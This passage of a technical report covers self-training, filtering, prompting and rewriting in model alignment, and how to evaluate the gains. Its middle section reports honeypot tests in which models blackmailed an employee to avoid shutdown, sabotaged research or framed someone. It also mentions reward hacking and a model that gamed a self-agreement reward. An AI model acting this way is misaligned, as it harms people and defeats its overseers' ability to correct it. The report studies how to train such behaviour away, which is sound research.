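Adding data that the loop did not select stops the drift before one view takes over. Suppose that part of each round's training set consists of fresh examples split evenly between the two care-home views, and the rest comes from the slightly biased judge above. Setting the new share equal to the old one gives the long-run balance:

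| Fresh examples in each training set | Long-run share favouring the care home |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |

Mixing in just 10% reference data keeps both views in the model's answers, but keeping them close to balance takes much more. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in reference data can limit how far the model moves, measured by KL divergence, while still raising the average reward above its starting level. Their limit holds only if selected responses make up less than 1/n of the training set, which is a quarter for best-of-4. In their image experiments, a mixture with one-third selected data kept the ten kinds of object roughly balanced and still improved the reward.

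Users' opinions may shift as they read a model's answers, which makes the final outcome harder to predict. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which simulated users gradually come to prefer what the model already produces. Without fresh data, whichever option has a large enough early lead takes over. An image model whose simulated users initially preferred planes was producing more than 95% planes after 20 rounds, and one whose users initially preferred cats moved towards cats. When 90% of each training set was ordinary data, both runs stayed close to an even mixture.

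Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same result from any starting point. Their proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of each training set, a condition they call conservative. Fresh data protects less well against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when attackers had influenced the selection.

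Replaying earlier samples is cheaper than collecting new data, and Meta used it to restore abilities that Llama 2 had lost. Wu and colleagues replayed first-round data and limited the number of rounds because they worried about collapse. However, they replayed only the general responses, so all the safety examples in each round came from the latest model. Retraining from the base model does not solve this either, since the new examples still carry the preferences of earlier rounds.

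Replay can restore only the variety that the original generator had. If that generator gave one dominant verdict on questions where people are evenly divided, as Russo and colleagues found, replay will preserve the imbalance. For such questions, some of the fresh examples should come from people who hold the missing views. The developer should also count how many answers take each view after every round, because a declining view is easier to restore while the generator still produces some answers that take it.

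## Filtering compared with prompting and rewriting

A filter can only keep answers that the generator already writes. A developer can also change the answers, either by adding instructions to the prompt during sampling or by having a model rewrite each answer afterwards. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried all three approaches on ethical dilemmas and measured how the trained models behaved.

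### The test scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional workplaces, where they could read email and use tools on their own. Each model had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, a setup researchers call a honeypot. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that the employee is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

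The experiments used three honeypots, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers were trying to improve, acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehavior came largely from a gap in safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chats without tools, so when Claude worked as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

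### Filtering on the action

The researchers first trained on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical shortcut. In one, an assistant that diagnoses faults in ships is competing with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The model responded to each scenario, and a language model prompted to act as judge discarded every transcript in which the assistant took the shortcut. About 10,000 transcripts remained, totaling 30 million tokens.

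Fine-tuning on these examples reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, even though each one showed an assistant turning down a temptation much like those in the test.

Selecting transcripts by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used in its chat training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

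### Sampling with added instructions

The researchers then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, filtered them by the action taken, as before, and removed the instructions before training. This is context distillation followed by rejection sampling. The most successful instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on this data reduced misalignment to about 3%, and using 85 million tokens of it reduced the rate to about 1%.

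The assistant behaves well in both sets of transcripts but explains itself differently. In the ship-repair example, sampled without an instruction, the assistant mostly discusses its goals and the rival's safety failures, and dismisses sabotage in one sentence. In an example sampled with the instruction, the assistant could improve its standing by altering performance data. It identifies this as falsifying records, considers the compliance rules, and decides to document the problem and challenge the unfair metric through proper channels.

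Anthropic's shorter account describes the 3% dataset as "rewriting the responses", but the longer post shows that the model wrote new answers under the new instructions. Developers can therefore get this result without a second pass.

Different filters discard different numbers of transcripts, so differences in dataset size could have explained some of the results. To check, the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, with similar results.

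During training only, they also instructed the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, placing this instruction before responses in which the assistant behaved very well. This reduced misalignment further, perhaps because the model learned to behave well even when the prompt encouraged the opposite. Azarbal had already used the same idea in work on reward hacking.

### The difficult advice dataset

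All of this training used scenarios that closely resembled the test, so a model could learn to recognise honeypots without becoming better behaved in general. The researchers therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The pipeline had six steps:

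1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how the model should think and behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem that has moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the prompt, for example by cutting background that a real user would not bother to give.
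5. Sample a response with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the response to fit that section better.

In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay while approval is sought, but in 2019 an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to recommend a percentage. It asks what caused the 2019 failure, suggests allowing immediate automatic action only where it is easy to reverse, and proposes ways to speed up approval. A judge that penalised any refusal to commit might have rejected this answer, although it gives the architect useful suggestions.

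The dataset contained only 3 million tokens, yet it reduced misalignment about as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots. (The post's introduction gives the final rate as zero, but its comparison with the ablations implies about 1%.)

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by reward model score | above 15% |
| Honeypots, filtered on the action | 15% |
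| Honeypots sampled with the best instruction, then filtered | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

Step 4 made no difference beyond the margin of error, but step 6, the final rewrite, was essential. Without it, training on the dataset was hardly better than no training, even though the model had been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote its answers.

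Added instructions were enough on the honeypots but not on the advice prompts. The advice dataset was about a tenth the size of the smaller honeypot dataset, was less similar to the test, and used a different instruction. Any of these could explain the gap, but the experiments did not test them separately.

Claude Sonnet 4 carried out these steps and was also the model being trained, so the rewriting did not depend on a stronger model. It could improve its own answers when given the relevant principles. This is similar to the generation-verification gap, except that the second pass produces a new answer instead of choosing among existing ones.

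### Behaviour outside the honeypots

Anthropic's automated alignment assessment tests for a broader range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of it to compare the original Sonnet 4, models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot datasets, and the model trained on difficult advice. The advice model did best overall on misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots similar to the test did not reduce misalignment on this assessment.

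Training on the honeypot scenarios reduced misalignment in those scenarios to 1% but did little to change the underlying behaviour. A developer who looked only at the honeypot results would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite that grades an agent's reasoning separately from its actions, found that Sonnet 4.5 acted well and reasoned fully in 85.4% of scenarios, compared with 99.5% for the later Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so the advice data may account for only part of the gap.

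Practice in giving advice may not change what a model does when it acts for itself. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) notes that a model can call an action wrong when asked as an observer and then take that action as an agent. The study measures this gap with matched versions of each scenario, and its subtitle attributes the outcome to post-training. The effect of the advice data seems to have carried over to action in Anthropic's experiments, but developers should test for this rather than assume it.

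The published blackmail scenarios are no longer a good test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran agentic misalignment scenarios on four models, with three runs in each of 16 conditions, and found no harmful actions. It concludes that companies' training now makes models refuse these scenarios, and that a real test needs harder, less public ones. Anthropic has since explored new simulated deployments and found further concerning behaviour.

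Training on documents is another option besides selection, prompting and rewriting. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from documents and from good chat data added to each other and lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Why the filter achieved so little

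Anthropic's filter was a weak form of selection. If the model misbehaved as often on the training scenarios as on the test, the judge would have accepted 78% of the transcripts. The KL divergence between the accepted transcripts and the generator would then have been ln(1/0.78), or about 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for choosing the better of two samples.

The size of the first training update gives the same picture. Across all of a model's own samples, the average update is zero. If the judge rejects a share r of them, then

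average update from accepted samples = −(r / (1 − r)) · average update from rejected samples

When the filter rejects 22% of transcripts (r = 0.22), training on the accepted ones moves the model away from the rejected ones only 28% as strongly as training directly against them does. With r = 0.9, it would do so nine times as strongly. Training on the output of a filter that passes nearly everything therefore changes the model's behavior very little.

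Other developers have used even weaker filters. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models generated their own safety training data and a classifier discarded unsafe responses. For the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the classifier discarded less than 1% of responses, so any improvement in those models must have come almost entirely from how the responses were generated.

The filter on honeypots also checked only whether the assistant took the shortcut. It passed both transcripts with one dismissive sentence about sabotage and transcripts with a careful discussion, so the training set contained the two in roughly the generator's usual proportions. The result is evidence against filtering on the action, but it does not rule out best-of-n with a judge that scores reasoning. To test that, one would sample many responses to each scenario without extra instructions, keep the best-reasoned one,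 and train on those. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

They conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. This is plausible, but the added instructions changed more than the reasons, since they also directed the model to oppose deception and defer to people. Training may have taught the model to act as if those instructions were still in the prompt. Comparing well-reasoned and poorly reasoned responses sampled under the same instruction would help separate the two explanations.

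### A judge of reasoning has to be competent

The reward model's failure shows that replacing a pass-or-fail check with a numerical score is not enough. Reward models learn from human choices, which don't fully reveal the reasons behind them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Preferences* that the same choice can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons. They also found that the reasons people gave for individual choices mostly concerned direct, correct answers, while safety, fairness and tone came up much more often when people said what values AI should have. A reward model trained on everyday conversations will therefore have seen few examples of an agent considering sabotage.

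Prompted judges can fail too. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports tests in which judges scored written critiques of arguments. On one set of examples, an untrained judge gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of worthless critiques written by models, compared with 10% of equally worthless ones written by people. After training, the judge gave none of the model-written ones such a score. The untrained judge may have been responding to fluent or confident writing. However, other judges had helped choose the model-written critiques for the dataset, so it probably contained an unusually high share of critiques that judges overrate.

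A developer who wants to select answers for their ethical reasoning should first check that the judge can tell a sound argument from a polished but empty one in the setting where the model will be used.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method that trains on reasoning about rules comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI used it on its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four stages:

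1. Sample responses to safety-related prompts, with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy in the system prompt. The reasoning in these responses refers to the policy.
2. Score the responses with a reward model that also sees the policy, and discard the poor ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

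Nobody has to write example answers. Training on the reasoning teaches the model the content of the policy, so that it can recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Anthropic's datasets differed in that the researchers had turned off extended thinking and the reasons appeared in the reply itself.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. These results are for the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much the filter contributed.

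Informal experiments of a similar kind by a forum commenter, williawa, suggest that filtering mainly adds reliability. Without filtering, 80% to 90% of the samples mentioned the relevant rules in their reasoning. A model trained on these samples did about as well in obvious cases as one trained on filtered samples. But when the training covered only single-turn conversations and the test had several turns, it mentioned the rules about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the model trained on filtered samples. The comment doesn't include details of the models or sample sizes, and the figures measure how often the rules were mentioned, not how well they were applied.

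*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter more formally in an open version of the method. (The name resembles STaR and STAR-S, but STAR-1 is a dataset and involves no repeated loop.) The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with a safety policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored every response on whether it was safe, used only the relevant rules, and gave logical reasoning that matched the answer. About 6% of the responses (2,368) received full marks on all three. The researchers selected 1,000 of these, keeping a mix of topics and sources, and fine-tuned smaller models on them.

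To test the filter, they trained two models on 1,000 examples with middling scores instead:

| Model | Before training | Middling examples | Top-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.8% | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 45.4% | 83.9% | 93.3% |

The figures are average rates of safe responses on four tests. Better examples raised the average by about 12 points with dataset size held fixed, so a strict judge that reads the reasoning can make a real difference.

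This is still not a direct test of best-of-n on ethical reasoning. The score combined three criteria, so the gain may not have come from the reasoning. Each request had only one response, so the filter was also choosing between requests, and the top-scoring examples may have scored well because their cases were clearer. Another model wrote the answers, and the requests, unlike the clinic question, were plainly harmful.

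Including the reasoning in the training examples helped some models but not others. Among models that reason before answering, removing it lowered safety by an average of 18.5 points. Three ordinary chat models improved more without it, gaining an average of 14.3 points compared with 10.7. Training also made models refuse harmless requests. After Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, two of the models answered 78.1% of harmless requests, up from 68.9%, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

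STAR-S later put deliberative alignment into a loop, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tried to reduce remaining unsafe behaviour by tracing it to the base model.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that rewards traits such as honesty, openness to correction and the ability to explain one's thinking, instead of compliance with a policy. The researchers mixed a small amount of trait data into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the resulting model outperformed one with the same amount of training on 44 of 53 other evaluations. Even when the trait data came only from conversations about health, the model cheated and deceived less in other areas. This supports judging how a model answers as well as what it concludes, though the study did not compare this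 approach with judging conclusions alone.

Deliberative alignment also depends on the written policy and on the judge that interprets it. The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that the model judges its own outputs within the training loop without human feedback, so a mistake in the initial set-up could become entrenched. He thinks the method helps a well-intentioned model follow its rules more accurately, but could make a badly intentioned one more effective. A policy about prohibited content also gives little guidance on questions like the clinic worker's, which involve weighing a duty to report against the risk of retaliation.

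### When to filter, change the prompt or rewrite

A developer can choose among filtering, prompting and rewriting by sampling about ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts and having people who know the field read the answers. The choice depends on how often a good answer appears and on what the other answers lack.

Filtering is the natural choice when good answers appear regularly and a tested judge can find them. If nearly every answer passes, the developer should make the judge stricter or skip the filter.

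How strict the filter should be depends partly on how many examples are available. Wang and colleagues could discard all but 6% of theirs because they started with 41,000. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, keeping 75% of the responses gave the best results, and keeping only 25% was generally worse than keeping them all.

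Changing the sampling prompt makes more sense than filtering when good answers are rare but the model can write them if asked. Suppose the generator gives a careful answer 1% of the time. Ten samples will include one only about 10% of the time, and the judge may then fail to pick it. If an added instruction raises the rate to 30%, ten samples will include a careful answer about 97% of the time. Sampling the same prompts with and without the instruction shows whether it does raise the rate. The instruction should describe how to reason and leave the conclusion open. A filter is still useful afterwards to remove the failures.

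If an instruction doesn't raise the rate of good answers enough, supplying good answers from another source can help. In the GRPO study, supplying safe reference answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%.

Rewriting is most useful when every answer has some good parts but none has them all. In the earlier example, where a first-rate answer needs five considerations and the model includes each one 30% of the time, even a perfect judge with ten candidates finds a complete answer only 2.4% of the time. If a second pass adds each missing consideration 80% of the time and removes none, each consideration appears in 86% of the rewritten answers, and all five appear in 47% of them. This takes one answer and one rewrite, while filtering takes ten answers and ten judgments.

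*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives some further support with a method that revises answers without any training. The model considers rules about behaviour and rules about safety, then revises its answer as a whole. Leaving out the revision lowered the results. The overall score was slightly higher with the revision last (62.5%) than with it first (about 61%).

Rewriting may add a false statement, make all the answers sound alike, or name principles without applying them, as Bell and colleagues suspected in *Reflect*. If a different model does the rewriting, it may also pass on traits that no filter can detect. The judge should therefore compare each rewrite with the original, in both orders, and keep the original if it is better.

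None of the three methods reliably supplies a fact the model doesn't know. If the best answer to the clinic worker depends on a local reporting duty, the developer has to include that duty in the prompt for sampling or for rewriting.

Developers can also combine the methods, and the filter should come last so that it can catch errors from the earlier steps. Kutasov and colleagues used this order for their constitutional documents, which Claude drafted, rewrote and then scored. For the clinic question, the developer could ask the generator to establish the facts before giving advice, then have it revise the answer against a reference sheet on reporting rules and retaliation. The filter would then reject any version that misstates the law or recommends reporting for a bad reason.

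## Checking that the gain comes from selection

Training a model on its own selected answers changes several things at once. It introduces a new set of prompts, reinforces one format, and may teach the model to follow an instruction from the sampling prompt. Any of these could improve the model's answers even if the judge had chosen at random.

### Four comparisons

| Compare the trained model with | What the difference measures |
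|---|---|
| The untrained generator | The effect of the whole procedure |
| The generator with the sampling instructions in its prompt | What training adds to prompting |
| A model trained on randomly chosen samples | What the judge contributes |
| Best-of-n from the old generator | What the model loses by imitating selected answers |

The random samples should come from the same prompts, under the same instructions and in the same number as the selected ones.

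Developers often skip the random control, but *daVinci-Agency* (2026) shows why it is needed alongside the untrained model. Researchers had GLM-4.6, a large open model, work on software tasks built from real code changes and then judge each result against the change that human developers had made. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own work, with and without filtering by these judgments.

| Version of GLM-4.6 | Average score on five tests |
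|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.405 |
| Trained without rejection sampling | 0.205 |
| Trained with rejection sampling | 0.421 |

The model trained on data filtered by rejection sampling scored 0.216 higher than the one trained on unfiltered data, but only 0.016 higher than the untrained model. The other 0.200 is damage from training on the unfiltered data. The 0.016 gain came entirely from one test of scientific programming, and the average on the other four tests fell slightly. The judge also sent comments back to the model for up to three revisions, so some of the improvement in the data may come from revision rather than selection. The tasks involved software and tool use, not ethics, so these results are weak evidence of how much selection would help with ethical dilemmas.

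Unfiltered training can also help. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, and its success rate on new problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Training on a model's ordinary samples should on average change nothing at first, but the researchers had altered the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens, so the training text differed from the model's usual output. They also tried many temperatures on the original model, and the best reached only 43.5%. A developer should tune the original model in the same way before claiming that the fine-tuned one is better.

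*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a similarly surprising result in reinforcement learning. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, a random control supported the method. Rewards based on rankings of a software agent's behaviour raised average accuracy from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random rewards of similar size left it at 30.9%.

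Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran careful controls in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. Their model wrote complete small video games, and a strict filter kept those that launched without errors. A lenient filter accepted 887 of 888 projects. They added 67 projects from each filter to the same reference examples and trained a model on each set. They trained another model on 67 duplicates of reference projects.

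| Added training data | New projects that launched |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| 67 projects from the strict filter | 13.6% |
| 67 projects from the lenient filter | 8.6% |
| 67 duplicated reference projects | 5.6% |

The amount of data cannot explain the difference between the filters, so the gain came from what the strict filter rejected.

### More reliable, or able to do something new?

Selection may teach a model to do something new, or it may make an existing ability more reliable. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing the model before and after training, both with one sample per problem and with many. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples succeeds.

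Training can raise a model's success rate with one sample per problem but lower it with many. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a harder one in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate with one sample rises from 27.5% to 45%. But the average chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct falls from 98% to 53%, because the trained model almost never solves the harder problem.

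Strozzi (2026) ran this test on a STaR-style loop in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. For each task, a small model, Qwen3-4B, received two examples of a text transformation and wrote a short program to perform it. An exact interpreter checked the program on further examples. Strozzi trained the model for two rounds on its own correct programs, then compared it with the starting generator on two sets of 200 tasks.

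| Model | Easier tasks, 8 samples | Easier tasks, 64 samples | Harder tasks, 8 samples | Harder tasks, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model does better than the starting generator at 8 samples but worse at 64. This happened on both sets of tasks in all four training runs. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, but its judge made no errors, so a faulty judge can't explain the result.

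Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already found this pattern with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Base models caught up with their trained versions when both were given tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers improved results at every number of samples.

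ProRL (2025), which used longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, gave the opposite result. According to Strozzi, the trained model did better at every number of samples and solved problems that its base model never solved. Strozzi warns that the base model may have had too few attempts at those problems. In the text-transformation experiment, the model solved none of the three to five examples of some task types, but it solved 5% to 38% of the examples of those types in a larger set.

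In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested the released ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems. The model scored 11.4 points higher than its base model with one sample per problem, but 2.1 points lower with 128. The loss came from 33 problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did, often because it kept giving the same wrong answer.

But Yang also found that many published crossovers are weaker than they look. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on response length, only one passed a test for a real crossover, and it passed narrowly. None passed after correction for multiple tests. Two larger models showed no reliable loss even with a generous limit. The limit matters because base models often write longer answers. At one common setting, the software cut off 30.6% of a base model's responses but 2.0% of ProRL's, which made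 training look better than it was.

Results also vary by task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), trained models did better than their base model on logic puzzles even with many samples. Zhou and colleagues found that three rounds of filtering raised the share of game tasks solved within 32 attempts from 84% to 100%.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the mixed results. Liu models training as moving probability between strategies that apply to many prompts. If each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, any gain in average success must lower success on at least one prompt. If one strategy is at least as good as the others everywhere, training can favour it without lowering success on any prompt. Asking about the facts first may be at least as good as other strategies for most workplace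 dilemmas, but not for someone who needs to call an ambulance.

### Applying the test to value questions

All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. For a dilemma, "solved" has to mean that an answer meets a written standard. An answer to the clinic worker might have to ask what they saw, state the reporting rules correctly, warn about retaliation and give a reasoned recommendation. Graders could require all four or score each one and set a pass mark.

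The pass mark affects the result, because both models will reach a low mark within a few samples and neither will reach a very high one. A developer should choose the mark before seeing the results and then check whether a stricter one changes the conclusion.

False acceptances are a bigger problem, because every extra sample is another chance for one. Suppose a generator never writes a good answer, but the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its bad ones. With 64 samples, the generator will seem to solve 96% of dilemmas. If the judge wrongly accepts only 1%, the figure is still 47%. Such a judge could make the old generator seem to have abilities it lacks, which would hide a real gain from training. People therefore need to confirm the answers that count as successes.

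Checking only verdicts has a similar effect, since a model that guesses between "report it" and "say nothing" will usually give the accepted verdict within a few samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to mathematics tests with few possible answers. It proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if the share of correct samples is at least τ. For advice, a developer could report the share of dilemmas on which at least 80% of answers meet the standard. This measure suits a chat system because its users normally see one answer.

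On questions like the care-home one, the developer should check whether the 64 samples include a good answer for each defensible view, not just one good answer overall, since training may have stopped the model from expressing one of those views.

Even with these changes, the test is less certain for values than for mathematics. Graders may disagree about which answers pass, and their disagreements matter most when one answer in 64 decides the result. It is also harder to say what counts as new, because an answer that combines five familiar considerations for the first time could reflect a new ability or a lucky combination of old ones.

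### Why the evaluating judge must be different

If the judge that selected the training answers also grades the trained model, the model gets credit for learning the judge's mistakes.

Suppose 40% of the old generator's answers are good and 30% sound confident, and that the two traits are unrelated. The selecting judge picks a confident answer over a hesitant one regardless of quality. When both answers have the same tone, it picks the better one. Training raises the share of confident answers to 80% but lowers the share of good ones to 30%.

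| Evaluator | Trained model's win rate against the old generator |
|---|---|
| The selecting judge | 73% |
| A different judge that has the same bias half the time | 59% |
| A judge without the bias | 45% |

The selecting judge's scores show a large improvement, although the advice has become worse. Scores from a different model that shares some of the judge's bias still show an improvement. STAR-S and Reflect-Reasoning both used separate evaluators, but people should also grade a sample of the answers.

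In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on math problems by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer to each problem. Its accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the model learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem, so its reward jumped while its accuracy on new problems collapsed.

### A worked evaluation

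In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer samples eight answers to each of several thousand dilemmas, instructing the model to establish the facts before giving advice. A judge picks the best answer from each set of eight, and the developer trains one copy of the model on these answers without the instruction. The developer trains a second copy on one random answer from each set.

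The developer then uses 500 new dilemmas, none of them reworded training prompts, to test both models, the old generator with and without the instruction, and best-of-8 from the instructed generator. Each system gives one final answer per dilemma. Three people grade every answer without knowing which system wrote it, and the majority decides whether it is good.

| System | Good answers | Only the model trained on selected answers is good | Only this system is good | Lead of the model trained on selected answers |
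|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on selected answers | 225 (45%) | | | |
| Untrained generator | 150 (30%) | 125 | 50 | 15 ± 5.0 points |
| Generator with the instruction | 190 (38%) | 105 | 70 | 7 ± 5.1 points |
| Trained on random answers | 185 (37%) | 100 | 60 | 8 ± 4.9 points |
| Best-of-8, with the instruction | 270 (54%) | 65 | 110 | −9 ± 5.1 points |

The margins use the fact that all the systems answered the same dilemmas. If only the trained model gives a good answer on b of N dilemmas, and only the other system does on c, then

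95% margin = 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the margin on the random control from 4.9 points to 6.1.

The trained model gained 15 points over the untrained generator. Training on randomly chosen answers would have given it 7 of those points, so selection contributed the other 8. The model also beats the instructed generator, so training added something the prompt alone did not, but it has not matched best-of-8.

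The share of the best-of-n gain that the model kept is

share kept = (trained − generator) / (best-of-n − generator) = (45 − 30) / (54 − 30) = 62.5%

Both differences include the effect of the instruction. Leaving it out gives a stricter measure:

share of the selection gain kept = (45 − 37) / (54 − 38) = 50%

The numerator compares training on selected answers with training on random ones, and the denominator compares best-of-8 with one instructed sample. Yue and colleagues used a related measure, the base model's success rate with 256 samples minus the trained model's success rate with one. This gap stayed above 40 points for every reinforcement learning method they tested. Their measure relies on an answer key that can find any correct answer, whereas best-of-n depends on the actual judge.

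The share can exceed 100%. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) trained models to imitate a compute-intensive sampling method that favours responses to which the model already gives high probability. The trained models sometimes outperformed that method.

To put error bars on a ratio, the developer can draw 500 dilemmas at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio, then do this a few thousand times. If the systems' successes overlap about as much as in the table, the middle 95% of results will run from roughly 44% to 81% for the simple share and from 15% to 85% for the stricter one. The test therefore gives reasonable evidence that selection helped, but little evidence of how much of its benefit survived training.

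Using four times as many dilemmas would halve these ranges. Extra answers to the same dilemmas help less, because they reduce only the randomness in sampling and not the effect of which dilemmas the developer included. Yang estimated that a comparison using about a million responses would have an 88% chance of detecting a loss if they were spread over 4,000 problems, but only a 49% chance if they were spread over 1,000 problems with four times as many samples each.

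These error bars also leave out variation between training runs. In Strozzi's experiment, gains on the harder tasks appeared to be speeding up in one run, but across four runs they were slowing down. If selection beat the random control by 5, 8 and 11 points in three pairs of runs, the average lead would be 8 points with a margin of error of about 7.5, so the interval would barely exclude zero.

A model that gives good advice may still behave badly, so a developer who wants to claim that training improved more than the model's advice needs a broader assessment like the one in *Teaching Claude Why*.

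To look for new or lost abilities, the developer can draw 64 answers from both the old and the trained model on each of 100 dilemmas. A judge screens the answers, and people read the accepted ones until they find one that meets the standard. Suppose the old model succeeds on 90 dilemmas and the trained model on 86, including eight that only the old model solves and four that only the trained model solves. The difference of 4 points has a margin of error of almost 7, so it doesn't show which model can solve more dilemmas. The trained model's answers to the eight it lost are still worth reading, because they may all lack the same warning or point of view.
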